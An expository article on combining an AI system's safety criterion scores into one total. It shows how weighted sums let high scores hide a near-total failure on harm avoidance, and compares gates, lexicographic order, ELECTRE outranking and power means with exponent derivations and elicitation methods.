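# Scoring safety with power means, where one failed criterion can bring the total to zero

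## How a weighted sum can hide a failure

A safety score is a single number that summarises how well an AI system behaves on several criteria, such as honesty, privacy and the avoidance of harm. To produce it, an evaluator first gives the system a *criterion score* for each criterion, which here is a number from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (fully met). The evaluator then applies an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the criterion scores into one total. The choice of rule matters because two ordinary formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

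Power means are a family of aggregation rules with one adjustable number, the exponent, which sets how strongly the lowest scores pull the total down. At exponents of zero or below, a single criterion score of 0 makes the total 0. At an exponent of 1 the power mean is the familiar weighted sum, and the trouble with the weighted sum is the main reason for looking at the rest of the family. To compute it, the evaluator chooses a positive weight for each criterion, so that the weights add to 1, multiplies each criterion score by its weight and adds up the results:

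S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and so on. With equal weights the weighted sum is the ordinary average.

An evaluator might score systems on five criteria weighted 0.2 each, the fifth being the avoidance of harm. System A scores 0.95 on the first four and 0.05 on the fifth. System B scores 0.70 on all five. The weighted sum is 0.77 for A and 0.70 for B, so A ranks higher, even though it fails almost completely at avoiding harm and B fails none of the criteria. A's high scores on the other four criteria make up for its failure on the fifth, which is usually called *compensation*. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell A from a system that scores 0.77 on every criterion.

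### Why no choice of weights prevents it

The problem does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proved a general result that covers every weighted sum with at least two criteria and positive weights. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 or lose a minus sign.

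Whatever positive weights are used, a weighted sum can rank a system that fails completely on a critical criterion above one that does not. If the critical criterion has weight wⱼ, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else has a total of 1 − wⱼ. A system that scores b on every criterion has a total of b. The first system therefore ranks higher whenever b is above 0 and below 1 − wⱼ. Such a b always exists because no single weight can reach 1 while the other weights are positive.

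With five equal weights, a system that scores zero on one criterion and 1 on the rest totals 0.80, so it outranks a system that scores 0.79 on every criterion. With twenty equal weights, it totals 0.95 and outranks a system that scores 0.94 on every criterion. Putting more weight on the critical criterion lowers the failing system's total but doesn't bring it to zero. At a weight of 0.9, a system with a zero there and perfect scores elsewhere totals 0.10, which still beats a system that scores 0.05 on every criterion.

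Lonkar states the result as a reversal of order, in which the system with the higher total has the lower score on the critical criterion. Other scoring methods can produce this reversal too. If the total were the lowest criterion score, a system scoring 0.5 on every criterion would beat one scoring 0.6 on the critical criterion and 0.1 on another. The zero in the proof shows the weighted sum's particular weakness, which is that complete failure on a criterion lowers the total by exactly that criterion's weight compared with a perfect score, whatever the criterion measures.

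The proof shows only that such pairs of systems are possible. Hidden failures will be rare if systems that do well on four criteria nearly always do well on the fifth. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and offers no data on how often such failures occur. Lonkar therefore concludes only that an evaluator should not use a composite score to decide which systems are acceptable, but may use it to rank systems after deciding that by some other test.

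### When a weighted sum still acts as a veto

A weighted sum can block a system for a single failure if the evaluator adds a pass mark and sets it high enough. Let the pass mark be t, so that a system passes when its total is at least t. A system with a 0 on criterion i can reach at most 1 − wᵢ, and it reaches that only by being perfect everywhere else. Criterion i therefore has a veto exactly when 1 − wᵢ is below t, which is to say when

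wᵢ > 1 − t

Five equally weighted criteria each have a weight of 0.2, so each can block a pass only if the pass mark is above 0.80. With twenty, the pass mark must be above 0.95. The pass mark also limits how many criteria can have a veto. At a pass mark of 0.90, each criterion with a veto must have a weight above 0.10, and since the weights add to 1, there can be at most nine.

Near failures are harder to stop than complete ones. A system that scores x on criterion i can reach a total of 1 − wᵢ(1 − x) if it scores 1 on every other criterion. With five equally weighted criteria, a system that scores 0.05 on one of them can reach 0.81. A pass mark of 0.805 would therefore stop every system with a zero but could pass one with a 0.05. To stop every system that scores 0.5 or less on at least one criterion, the evaluator would have to set the pass mark above 0.90.

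A pass mark high enough to create such a veto can also reject systems that have no serious failure. Any pass mark above 0.80 rejects B, as well as a system that scores 0.80 on every criterion. The veto is also easy to lose by accident. Suppose a test suite has five equal criteria and a pass mark of 0.85, so that every criterion has a veto. If its maintainers extend the suite to twenty equal criteria without changing the pass mark, a system can score 0 on any three of them and still reach 0.85.

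### Weights as rates of exchange

The natural fix is to give the avoidance of harm a larger weight, which works up to a point in the running example. If the fifth criterion has weight w and the other four share the rest equally, A's total is 0.95 − 0.90w, which falls below B's 0.70 once w exceeds about 0.28. But if A's other four scores rise to 1.00, w has to exceed about 0.32 before B is ahead again. The evaluator chose a larger weight to show that harm matters a great deal, but the weight only sets how much the other scores must improve to offset a harm.

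Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, showed why this must be so. They wrote about indices that rank countries, but their argument applies to any weighted sum. If a system loses one unit on criterion j, it needs some gain on criterion r to keep the total unchanged. For a smooth aggregation rule, that gain is approximately the rate at which the total changes with xⱼ divided by the rate at which it changes with xᵣ. In a weighted sum those rates are the weights, so the required gain is wⱼ/wᵣ, whether the scores are high or low. The weights therefore set how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a gain of one unit makes up for a loss of one unit. Compared with B, system A scores 0.65 lower on the fifth criterion and 0.25 higher on each of the other four, which adds up to 1.00. The net gain is 0.35, and dividing it by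 the five criteria gives A's lead of 0.07.

The rate at which a weighted sum trades one criterion against another depends on the units, even when the importance of each criterion stays the same. Munda and Nardo imagine an index in which a loss of one percentage point of protected species trades against 100 million euros of national income. If income is measured per head instead, the same loss might trade against 100 euros, and the weight on income has to change even though nobody values wildlife any differently. Putting all the scores on a common scale does not remove the problem. Suppose every system under test scores between 0.90 and 1.00 on privacy, and the evaluator rescales that range to run from 0 to 1 to spread the systems out. A drop of 0.01 on the old scale becomes a drop of 0.10 on the new one. If the weight stays at 0.2, privacy now trades against the other criteria at ten times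 its former rate.

On this account, the defensible way to set weights is to ask a panel directly which trades it would accept. The panel compares two systems that differ on only two criteria and adjusts one score until it judges the systems equally good. If it decides that a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on privacy is exactly offset by a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 on helpfulness, then privacy's weight is three times that of helpfulness. Four independent judgements like this, together with the requirement that the weights add to 1, determine the weights of five criteria. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than assigning importance points, and that it assumes the scores are known without uncertainty.

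Suppose the panel says that no rise on the other four criteria could make up for a fall to 0.05 on the avoidance of harm. Then no set of positive weights can represent the panel's opinion for all possible values of the other scores, so the problem is the weighted sum itself rather than the choice of weights.

A weighted sum also requires that the rate of exchange between two criteria stay the same whatever the scores on the others, and a panel's answers may not meet this second condition. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the condition very strong and illustrates it with air pollution, where several acidifying gases together damage plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. An AI system's failures could well combine in the same way. A system that deceives its users and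 also mishandles their data may be worse than a separate deduction for each failure would suggest.

### Two meanings of "non-compensatory"

Munda and Nardo conclude that weights can express importance only under a non-compensatory rule. The term "non-compensatory" has a strict meaning and a loose one, and the difference between them is large for A and B.

The strict meaning of "non-compensatory" comes from decision theory. *Noncompensatory Preferences* (Fishburn, 1976) defines it for comparisons between two options, x and y. A preference is non-compensatory if it depends only on which criteria x is better on and which y is better on, not on how much better either option is. If another pair of options divides the criteria in the same way, the preference between them must be the same.

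A system A* that scores 0.95 on the first four criteria and 0.69 on the fifth would beat B on the first four and lose on the fifth, exactly as A does. A strictly non-compensatory rule must therefore treat A and A* alike when comparing them with B, although A fails badly on harm and A* falls short by only a hundredth. If the rule is a plain majority of criteria, both beat B by four to one. A rule can thus be strictly non-compensatory and still miss a failure that a safety score should catch. Fishburn also points out that, under such a rule, the first criterion may outweigh the second and the third individually but still lose to the two together.

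The definition also rules out most rankings. Fishburn proved that if a strictly non-compensatory preference ranks all the options consistently (ties allowed), and each criterion has at least three levels that differ in merit, then the preference must be *lexicographic*, meaning that the criteria have a fixed order of priority and the first one on which two options differ decides between them. A power mean gives each system a numerical total, so it always ranks systems consistently, but with finely graded scores that ranking is not lexicographic. Therefore, no power mean is strictly non-compensatory on such scores.

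Theorists have tried to find something between the extremes. In *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), Bouyssou (1986) proposed four versions of Fishburn's definition that differ in how they handle ties. The aim was apparently to rank aggregation rules by how much compensation they allow. A published review judged that this goal was still far off.

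People who build indices use "non-compensatory" more loosely, for a rule under which high scores do not fully make up for a low one. The OECD's handbook recommends the geometric mean, a product of the scores with the weights as exponents, to those who want "some degree of non compensability". In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The handbook also warns that neither kind of mean is suitable for an analyst who has ruled out trade-offs altogether. The looser sense is generally the one needed in discussions of safety scores, where the concern is that high scores will hide a very low one, because that concern depends on how low the score is.

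### Other rules applied to A and B

The table below gives the outcome for A and B under several rules. The settings in the second column are illustrative, and some outcomes depend on them.

| Rule | Setting | System A | System B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | equal weights | 0.77 | 0.70 | A ahead |
| Gates | 0.50 on every criterion | fails one | passes all | only B acceptable |
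| Lexicographic order | harm first | 0.05 | 0.70 | B ahead |
| Lexicographic order | any other criterion first | 0.95 | 0.70 | A ahead |
| Minimum | none | 0.05 | 0.70 | B ahead |
| Majority of criteria | one vote each | 4 votes | 1 vote | A ahead |
| ELECTRE I | majority 0.60, veto 0.50 | blocked by veto | too few votes | neither ahead |

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail test on one criterion that no other criterion can offset. If every criterion has a gate, an option is satisfactory exactly when it passes them all. Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) call this the conjunctive model in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*. They point out that the best of several options may still be bad, which a comparison with a fixed norm will reveal and a ranking will not. One drawback of gates is that a small difference in score can decide the result. If the gate is at 0.5, a score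 of 0.49 fails and a score of 0.51 passes. Another drawback is that gates do not rank the systems that pass them all. Gates are non-compensatory only in the loose sense, because they take account of how low a score is, though only at one point on the scale.

Lexicographic order can compare any two sets of scores, but it has little else in its favour here. If harm comes first, B beats A, as it should, but B also beats A* by 0.70 to 0.69, despite A*'s large lead on everything else. If honesty comes first, the comparison ends there and the evaluator never reaches A's score on harm. An evaluator who knew in advance which criterion would matter might accept this, but the rule doesn't suit someone who fears a failure on any of five criteria, because it usually compares only the first.

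Taking the lowest criterion score as the total removes the need to predict which criterion will fail. B beats A by 0.70 to 0.05 whichever criterion A fails. A power mean approaches this minimum as its exponent goes to negative infinity. But the minimum ignores the weights and every score above the lowest, so a system with one 0.70 and four perfect scores ties with B.

Outranking methods combine a vote with a veto. They began in France in the late 1960s and are most associated with Bernard Roy, who developed the ELECTRE family. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes the oldest of them, ELECTRE I, which counts x as at least as good as y if two conditions hold. The weights of the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y must add up to a set majority, and y must not lead x by more than a veto threshold on any criterion.

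Set the majority at 0.60 and the veto threshold at 0.50. A is at least as good as B on four criteria, with a combined weight of 0.80, so it has its majority. On harm, however, B leads by 0.65, and the veto blocks A. In the other direction B has only the fifth criterion behind it, with a weight of 0.20, and falls short of the majority. Neither system outranks the other. The weights here really do express importance, because they work as votes: stretching the scale of a criterion leaves the vote unchanged as long as the order of the systems on it stays the same. (The veto thresholds, which apply to differences in score, have to move with the scale.)

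It is reasonable to conclude that neither system is better, but that makes it hard to publish a ranking. Voting among criteria can also produce a cycle. The OECD reproduces an example from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century theorist of voting, with three countries and 60 indicators, of which 33 favour a over b, 42 favour b over c, and 35 favour c over a. Comparing each system with a fixed norm avoids both problems. Suppose the norm is a score of 0.60 on every criterion, and the majority and veto threshold stay the same. A meets the norm on four criteria but falls 0.55 short on the fifth, which is enough for a veto. B meets it on all five. The evaluator accepts B and rejects A without comparing them with each other.

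### Where a weighted sum is the right rule

The weighted sum does have merits. It is easy to break into its parts. A's total of 0.77 consists of four contributions of 0.19 and one of 0.01, and an evaluator who prints those five numbers beside the total hides nothing. The total is also stable. An error in scoring one criterion changes it by the error times the weight, so with five equal weights an error of 0.10 moves the total by 0.02. By contrast, under gates an error of 0.02 can turn a pass into a fail.

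In *On Some Statistical and Axiomatic Properties of the Injury Severity Score*, Dehouche (2021) argues for constant rates of exchange, using an example from a field where aggregation affects who gets treated first. The Injury Severity Score rates accident victims by grading each body region from 0 to 5 and adding the squares of the three worst grades. A patient with grades 5, 4 and 3 scores 50, and a patient with 4, 4 and 4 scores 48. If the second injury gets worse by one grade and the third improves by two, the first patient's score rises to 51 and the other's falls to 45. The same change counts as a deterioration in one patient and an improvement in the other, whereas a weighted sum would give it the same value for both. The objection applies to every power mean with an exponent other than 1, because its rate of exchange also changes with the scores.

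Figures in the same paper, from road-accident victims in Baltimore in 1968 and 1969, suggest why the inventors of the score wanted the squares. Among patients whose grades added up to 10, 43% of those with grades 4, 3, 3 died, compared with 59% of those with 5, 3, 2 and 62% of those with 5, 4, 1. Dehouche compared how much information about mortality each formula carries, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.46 for the plain sum, 0.55 for the sum of squares and 0.71 for the sum of cubes. The comparison rests on only twelve injury profiles, so the exact values deserve little trust, but the more a formula stressed the worst injury, the more closely it tracked who died. A plain sum trades points between injuries at a constant rate, which is useful when the thing being measured also has constant rates, but severe injury apparently does not.

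A weighted sum probably works well for many of the qualities that evaluators measure in an AI system. Most users would accept a little less brevity for a little more clarity, for example, at any level they are likely to meet. When other criteria don't trade off this way, an evaluator can use two rules together. Lonkar requires a system to reach a minimum total and also to clear a gate on each critical criterion. With a minimum total of 0.65 and gates at 0.50, A reaches the minimum total but fails the gate on harm, while B satisfies both requirements. The weighted sum then ranks the remaining systems, and high scores on other criteria can still make up for a low score on harm. A system with 0.95 on four criteria and 0.51 on harm totals 0.86 and ranks well above B. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on whether 0.50 was the right place for the gate.

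## The power mean and what its exponent does

Unlike a gate, a power mean needs no threshold. When the exponent is below 1, the lower a criterion's score already is, the more a further loss on it reduces the total. The exponent determines how strong this effect is.

To compute a power mean, the evaluator raises every criterion score to the power p, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p:

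M_p = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

The weights are positive and add to 1, as in the weighted sum. The final step returns the total to the original scale, so a system that scores 0.70 on every criterion totals 0.70 for any exponent. The formula has no value at p = 0, because 1/0 is undefined, so mathematicians use the weighted geometric mean there, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ. They also define the power mean at p = ∞ as the highest score and at p = −∞ as the lowest.

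System A scores 0.95 on four criteria and 0.05 on the avoidance of harm. At p = 2, the squares of these scores are 0.9025 and 0.0025, their weighted average is 0.7225, and the square root of that is 0.85. At p = −1, the evaluator averages reciprocals instead. The reciprocal of 0.95 is about 1.05 and the reciprocal of 0.05 is 20, so the weighted average is 0.84 + 4.00 = 4.84, and its reciprocal is 0.21. Because a negative power turns small numbers into large ones, the single bad score accounts for 4.00 of the 4.84, compared with 0.01 of the 0.77 in the weighted sum.

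| Exponent | Name | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | maximum | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| 1 | arithmetic mean (weighted sum) | 0.77 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.5 | none | 0.68 | 0.70 | B |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.70 | B |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.70 | B |
| −4 | none | 0.075 | 0.70 | B |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.05 | 0.70 | B |

The ranking reverses near p = 0.59. A single zero brings the total to zero only when p is 0 or lower, so an evaluator who wants B to rank above A does not have to accept that effect.

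The reversal point is specific to this pair of systems. If A's four high scores rose to 1.00, the reversal point would fall to about 0.45. The number of criteria matters even more. Suppose a system is scored on twenty equally weighted criteria and gets 0.95 on nineteen of them and 0.05 on the avoidance of harm. Its total is 0.82 at p = 0, and it falls behind a system with 0.70 on every criterion only when the exponent drops below about −0.49. The failure is as bad as A's but carries a quarter of the weight. An exponent that works for five criteria may therefore be too lenient for twenty.

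### The limits at zero and minus infinity

The geometric mean at p = 0 is the value that the formula approaches as p shrinks. To see why, suppose all the scores are above zero and take the natural logarithm of the total:

ln M_p = (1/p) × ln(w₁x₁^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)

A positive score x raised to the power p equals e^(p ln x), which is approximately 1 + p ln x when p is close to 0. The weights add to 1, so the weighted average inside the brackets is approximately 1 + p(w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ). The logarithm of 1 + u is approximately u when u is small, so the right-hand side is approximately 1/p times p(w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ). The p's cancel, leaving the weighted average of the logarithms. The errors in both approximations shrink faster than p, so they vanish in the limit even after division by p. Exponentiating then gives the geometric mean. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, reaches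 the same result with l'Hôpital's rule. For A, the total is 0.563 at p = 0.1, 0.531 at p = 0.01 and 0.527 at p = 0.

For the limit at minus infinity, let m be the lowest score and w its weight. (If several criteria tie for lowest, w is their combined weight.) Write the negative exponent as −q and take m outside the brackets:

M = m × [w₁(m/x₁)^q + … + wₙ(m/xₙ)^q]^(−1/q)

No ratio m/xᵢ exceeds 1, so the bracket is at most 1. The lowest score's ratio is exactly 1, so the bracket is at least w. Raising the bracket to the power −1/q reverses these inequalities, so the total lies between m and m × w^(−1/q). As q grows, −1/q approaches 0 and w^(−1/q) approaches 1, so the upper bound approaches m, and so does the total.

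The upper bound limits the total however good the other scores are. For A it is 0.25 at p = −1, 0.075 at p = −4, 0.059 at p = −10 and 0.051 at p = −100. At p = −1 the bound is the score divided by its weight, so a criterion with a weight of 0.05 and a score of 0.05 has a bound of 1, which does not restrict the total.

### Why the total never falls as the exponent rises

The totals for A rise with the exponent, from the bottom of the table to the top, as they do for every power mean. The simplest case compares p = 1 with p = 2. The weighted average of the squares, minus the square of the weighted average, is the variance of the scores, which is never negative. For A, the average of the squares is 0.7225 and the square of the average is 0.5929, so the variance is 0.1296. Because it is positive, the quadratic mean (p = 2) exceeds the arithmetic mean (p = 1).

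The general argument for two positive exponents, p below q, follows the same pattern. Write y for x^p, so that y^(q/p) is x^q. Because q/p is above 1, the curve of y^(q/p) bends upwards, and Jensen's inequality then shows that the weighted average of x^q is at least the weighted average of x^p, all raised to the power q/p. Taking the q-th root of both sides gives M_q ≥ M_p. The result extends to negative exponents because the power mean of the scores with exponent −p is the reciprocal of the power mean of their reciprocals with exponent p. The limit at zero connects the negative and positive cases.

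Leinster shows that for scores above zero, the total rises strictly with p unless all the scores are equal. B's total therefore stays flat while A's always climbs, so the two can change places only once. Two systems with uneven scores can change places more than once. Suppose one system scores 1.00 on three criteria and 0.30 on two, and another scores 0.83 on four and 0.25 on one. At p = 1 the first leads by 0.720 to 0.714. At p = 0 it trails by 0.62 to 0.65, and at p = −4 it leads again by 0.376 to 0.371. A stricter exponent therefore doesn't always favor the system with fewer low scores.

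The same problem occurs in ecology, where researchers measure species diversity with power means. Leinster cites counts of marine organisms from 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the exponent. He warns that a scientist could, knowingly or not, pick the exponent that favours the desired conclusion, and he recommends plotting the measure across the whole range of exponents. An evaluator could plot each system's safety score in the same way and publish the curve next to the headline total.

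### The price of a trade

Under a weighted sum, the rate at which a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another is the ratio of the weights. To find the corresponding rate for a power mean, raise both sides of the formula to the power p, so that M^p = w₁x₁^p + … + wₙxₙ^p. Now let xᵢ change slightly while the other scores stay fixed. The left side changes at the rate pM^(p−1) times the change in M, and the right side at the rate pwᵢxᵢ^(p−1). Setting them equal shows that the total changes with xᵢ at the rate

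wᵢ(M/xᵢ)^(1−p)

Dividing this by the same expression for criterion j gives the gain on j that offsets a small loss on i, per unit lost:

(wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p)

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, derive this rate for indices that combine measures such as income, health and education. If p is below 1, a low xᵢ makes the second factor large, so a loss counts for more when the score is already low. If p is above 1, the effect is the opposite. At p = 2, a loss on A's harm score counts for a nineteenth as much as an equal loss on one of its good scores, which is why exponents above 1 are a poor choice for safety scores of this kind.

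Economists summarise the exponent with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage change in the ratio xⱼ/xᵢ when the rate of exchange changes by one per cent and the total stays constant. The logarithm of the rate is a constant plus (1 − p) times the logarithm of xⱼ/xᵢ, so the elasticity is 1/(1 − p). A high elasticity means that the criteria easily stand in for each other. At p = 1 it is infinite, and the two criteria are perfect substitutes. At p = 0 it is 1, and with equal weights a gain of about one per cent on one criterion offsets a loss of one per cent on another.

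The next table applies both measures to A. The rate is how much a criterion at 0.95 would have to gain to offset each unit lost on harm. The last column gives the highest total a system with 0.05 on harm can reach, by scoring 1.00 on everything else.

| Exponent | Rate of exchange | Elasticity of substitution | Highest total with 0.05 on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2 | 0.71 |
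| 0 | 19 | 1 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 361 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| −4 | about 2.5 million | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| −∞ | no finite rate | 0 | 0.05 |

As long as every score is above zero, the rate is finite at every finite exponent. High scores can still make up for a sufficiently small loss if they have room to rise, so no finite exponent is non-compensatory in the sense of ruling out every trade. But the loss they can offset shrinks quickly as the exponent falls. If A's four good scores rise from 0.95 to 1.00, then at p = 1 its harm score could fall from 0.05 to zero and the total would still rise. At p = 0 the harm score could fall only to about 0.041 without lowering the total, and at p = −1 only to about 0.0495. At p = −4 it could fall by less than one ten-millionth.

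A negative exponent also limits how far other scores can compensate for a low one, while a weighted sum sets no such limit. Even if A's other scores could rise forever, its total at p = −1 could never exceed 0.25. High scores can still make up for small losses but not large ones, which is probably closer to what most people mean when they say that nothing should make up for a serious failure.

Whatever its exponent, the power mean shares a restriction with the weighted sum, in that the rate of exchange between two criteria does not depend on the scores on the others. Decancq and Lugo raise a related objection, that one exponent imposes the same substitutability on every pair of criteria. Years of education might substitute for income more readily than for years of health. They mention nesting the formula as one remedy. An evaluator could combine brevity and clarity into a usability score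 with p = 1, then combine that score with the avoidance of harm at p = −1.

### The exponent depends on how the scores were made

Raw measurements have to be converted into criterion scores before a power mean can combine them, and that conversion affects the rate of exchange between criteria as much as the exponent does. When Decancq and Lugo wrote, the United Nations calculated the Human Development Index with an exponent of 1 but took the logarithm of income first. The logarithm made the money value of a year of life expectancy depend on how rich a country was. Decancq and Lugo put that value at nearly 7,000 dollars for Belgium and about 300 for Côte d'Ivoire, although the index used the same weights for both.

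This dependence can be stated exactly for safety scores. Suppose x is the proportion of prompts that a system handles correctly. One evaluator uses x as the criterion score, and another uses x², the chance of handling two independent prompts correctly. A power mean with exponent p on the squared scores ranks systems exactly as a power mean with exponent 2p does on the original ones. At p = 0.5, the first evaluator scores A at 0.68 and B at 0.70. The second uses the same exponent but scores A at 0.59 and B at 0.49, because 2p = 1 gives the same ranking as the ordinary weighted sum of the original scores. Readers can therefore learn little from a published exponent unless the evaluator also publishes how the criterion scores were calculated.

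### What singles out the family

Many other formulas would also pull a total towards its lowest score. Part of the reason for using powers is a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo proved independently in 1930. They listed conditions that a reasonable average should meet and showed that only one type of formula meets them all. This formula converts each score with some function f, takes the ordinary average, and converts back with the inverse of f (Marichal, 2009, *Aggregation functions for decision making*). The function must be continuous and either always rising or always falling. Mathematicians call the result a *quasi-arithmetic mean*. Choosing f(x) = x^p gives the power mean, and f(x) = ln x gives the geometric mean.

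There are five conditions, and each amounts to a claim about safety when the numbers are safety scores.

- Symmetry means that the total stays the same if two criteria swap scores. It suits criteria of equal importance. János Aczél later dropped it and obtained the same formulas with unequal weights, using a slightly different condition in place of the last one below.
- Continuity means that a tiny change in a score cannot make the total jump. A gate violates it.
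- Strict increase means that an improvement on any criterion raises the total. The minimum violates it, since raising A's honesty score leaves the lowest score where it was.
- Idempotence means that a system with the same score everywhere gets that score as its total. A plain product violates it, because five scores of 0.70 multiply to 0.17.
- Decomposability means that an evaluator can replace the scores in a group of criteria with the group's own mean, repeated once for each criterion, and get the same total.

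Kiss and Shulman (2026) proved in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that any family of symmetric means that meets the other conditions on the list is also continuous. An evaluator with equally important criteria who gives up continuity to keep a gate must therefore give up another condition as well. Whether a corresponding result holds without symmetry, as unequal weights require, is still an open problem.

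Annihilation, where one zero makes the total zero, conflicts with strict increase because a system with a zero gains nothing by improving elsewhere. Leinster notes that every finite exponent gives a strictly increasing mean on scores above zero, but only the positive ones do once zero is a possible score. The theorem therefore doesn't support annihilation, and a designer who wants it has to argue for it on other grounds.

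Decomposability has the most practical appeal, because it lets separate teams each report one number. It also has the most doubtful consequence, which is that the privacy tests affect the total only through their mean, whatever the system's other scores are. Someone who thinks that certain failures are worse in combination should reject this condition, and with it the whole family of power means.

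Formulas other than power means also satisfy these five conditions. One is the exponential mean, which uses f(x) = e^x. Adding 0.10 to every score adds 0.10 to its total. *Homogeneity* requires that multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number. For example, halving every system's scores halves the totals and keeps the ranking the same. Adding this condition leaves only the power means. Marichal credits this result to Nagumo, and Leinster gives a full proof. If the designer weakens strict increase, so that an improvement must never lower the total but need not raise it, the minimum and the maximum also qualify.

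Homogeneity makes sense only if ratios of scores mean something, so that 0.60 is three times as good as 0.20. This is arguably true of the proportion of prompts that a system handles correctly, but generally not of ratings from 1 to 5, because the position of their zero is a convention. Suppose one system has ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, and another has 3 throughout. An evaluator who converts each rating r to (r − 1)/4 and uses the harmonic mean gets 0.45 for the first system and 0.50 for the second. One who converts it to r/5 gets 0.63 and 0.60, which reverses the order. Nagumo also proved that the arithmetic mean is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that shifts with the scores when their zero point changes and rescales with them when their unit changes. An evaluator who wants a stricter rule for such ratings has to choose a zero point first and justify it.

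Social welfare theorists have reached similar conclusions about combining the interests of different people. A table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which power means are permitted under each assumption about comparing people's utilities, given certain other axioms. If only differences in utility are comparable between people, only the sum is permitted. If only levels are comparable, only the minimum and the maximum are permitted, and if ratios are comparable, every exponent is. An evaluator who applies an exponent such as p = −1 to safety criteria is therefore claiming that 0.20 on privacy and 0.20 on honesty are equally far from perfect in proportional terms. That claim is hard to check, and few people who choose an exponent are likely to have thought about it.

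### Choosing an exponent by asking

Decancq and Lugo surveyed several dozen indices of well-being and poverty and found that most used the arithmetic mean (p = 1). The exceptions included the United Nations' Gender-related Development Index, which used an exponent of −1, and a few studies that tried exponents from −20 to 1. The mathematics doesn't determine which exponent to use, so someone has to judge which trade-offs are acceptable.

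A panel can set the weights first and then the exponent. When two criteria have equal scores, the ratio xⱼ/xᵢ is 1, so the rate of exchange between them depends only on their weights. The panel can therefore set the weights by answering questions about small trades between equal scores, much as in the procedure that Munda and Nardo describe for the weighted sum. Once the weights are known, one more question determines the exponent.

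For five equally weighted criteria, the question might run as follows. A system scores 0.90 on four criteria and 0.30 on the avoidance of harm. What score would a second system need on all five criteria to be exactly as good? The second system's total equals its common score at every exponent, so the evaluator only has to find the p that gives the first system the same total:

(0.8 × 0.90^p + 0.2 × 0.30^p)^(1/p) = the panel's answer

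The left side rises strictly with p, so there is at most one solution. An answer of 0.78 gives p = 1, 0.72 gives about 0, 0.64 about −1 and 0.56 about −2. If the panel settles on 0.60, trial and error gives p ≈ −1.5. An answer of 0.30 corresponds to the minimum, and anything lower fits no power mean. The method is fairly sensitive, since lowering the answer by 0.04, from 0.64 to 0.60, moves the exponent by half a unit.

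A second question can test whether one exponent is enough by lowering the first system's harm score from 0.30 to 0.05. With p = −1.5, the matching common score should be about 0.14. If the panel says 0.40 instead, the implied exponent is about −0.3, and no single power mean represents both judgements. The panel may have answered carelessly, or its members may think that trade-offs work differently near the bottom of the scale.

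Another approach is to infer the exponent from choices people have already made. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy maker who repeatedly chooses between two policies, each of which gives every person in a group some positive utility. The paper shows that if the weights are known, the number of choices needed to predict further choices well grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people times that logarithm. If a random quarter of the recorded choices are wrong, the paper's bound on the number needed is four times as large. The same mathematics would apply to a panel that compares systems on several criteria, but the panel would have to compare systems whose weak points differ enough to reveal the exponent.

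### Asking language models

An evaluator who chooses each question based on earlier answers needs fewer questions. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method and tests it on language models, though it deals with welfare across people rather than safety criteria. In each question, the respondent judges which of two outcomes is preferable, given the different losses they impose on several groups. The groups' weights are known, and the aim is to find the exponent that best represents the respondent's answers.

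Becquey and colleagues aggregate losses rather than scores, so a higher exponent makes the rule stricter instead of more lenient. They consider exponents of 1 and above, where 1 is the utilitarian rule of adding up the losses and a high exponent gives priority to whoever loses most. The same reversal would occur if an evaluator scored safety by shortfalls from 1. A's shortfalls are 0.05 on four criteria and 0.95 on harm, and B's are 0.30 on all five. At p = 1, A has the smaller mean shortfall, 0.23 against 0.30. At p = 2, A's rises to 0.43 while B's stays at 0.30, so B ranks as the better system.

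The method finds the exponent by repeated halving, as in a number-guessing game. Each question compares two outcomes that a respondent would rank one way if the exponent were below some value and the other way if it were above, so each answer removes part of the remaining range. The search halves the range according to how much the totals could differ, because equal steps in p can change the total by very different amounts. With two equally weighted groups and losses between 0 and 1, moving from p = 1 to p = 2 can change the total loss by about 0.21, while moving from 50 to 60 changes it by no more than about 0.002. When there are many equally weighted groups and the exponent lies between q and p, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log(log(p/q)/ε), where ε is the tolerated error in the total. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller adds about seven questions. In the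 experiments, with ε set at 0.0001, the search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25.

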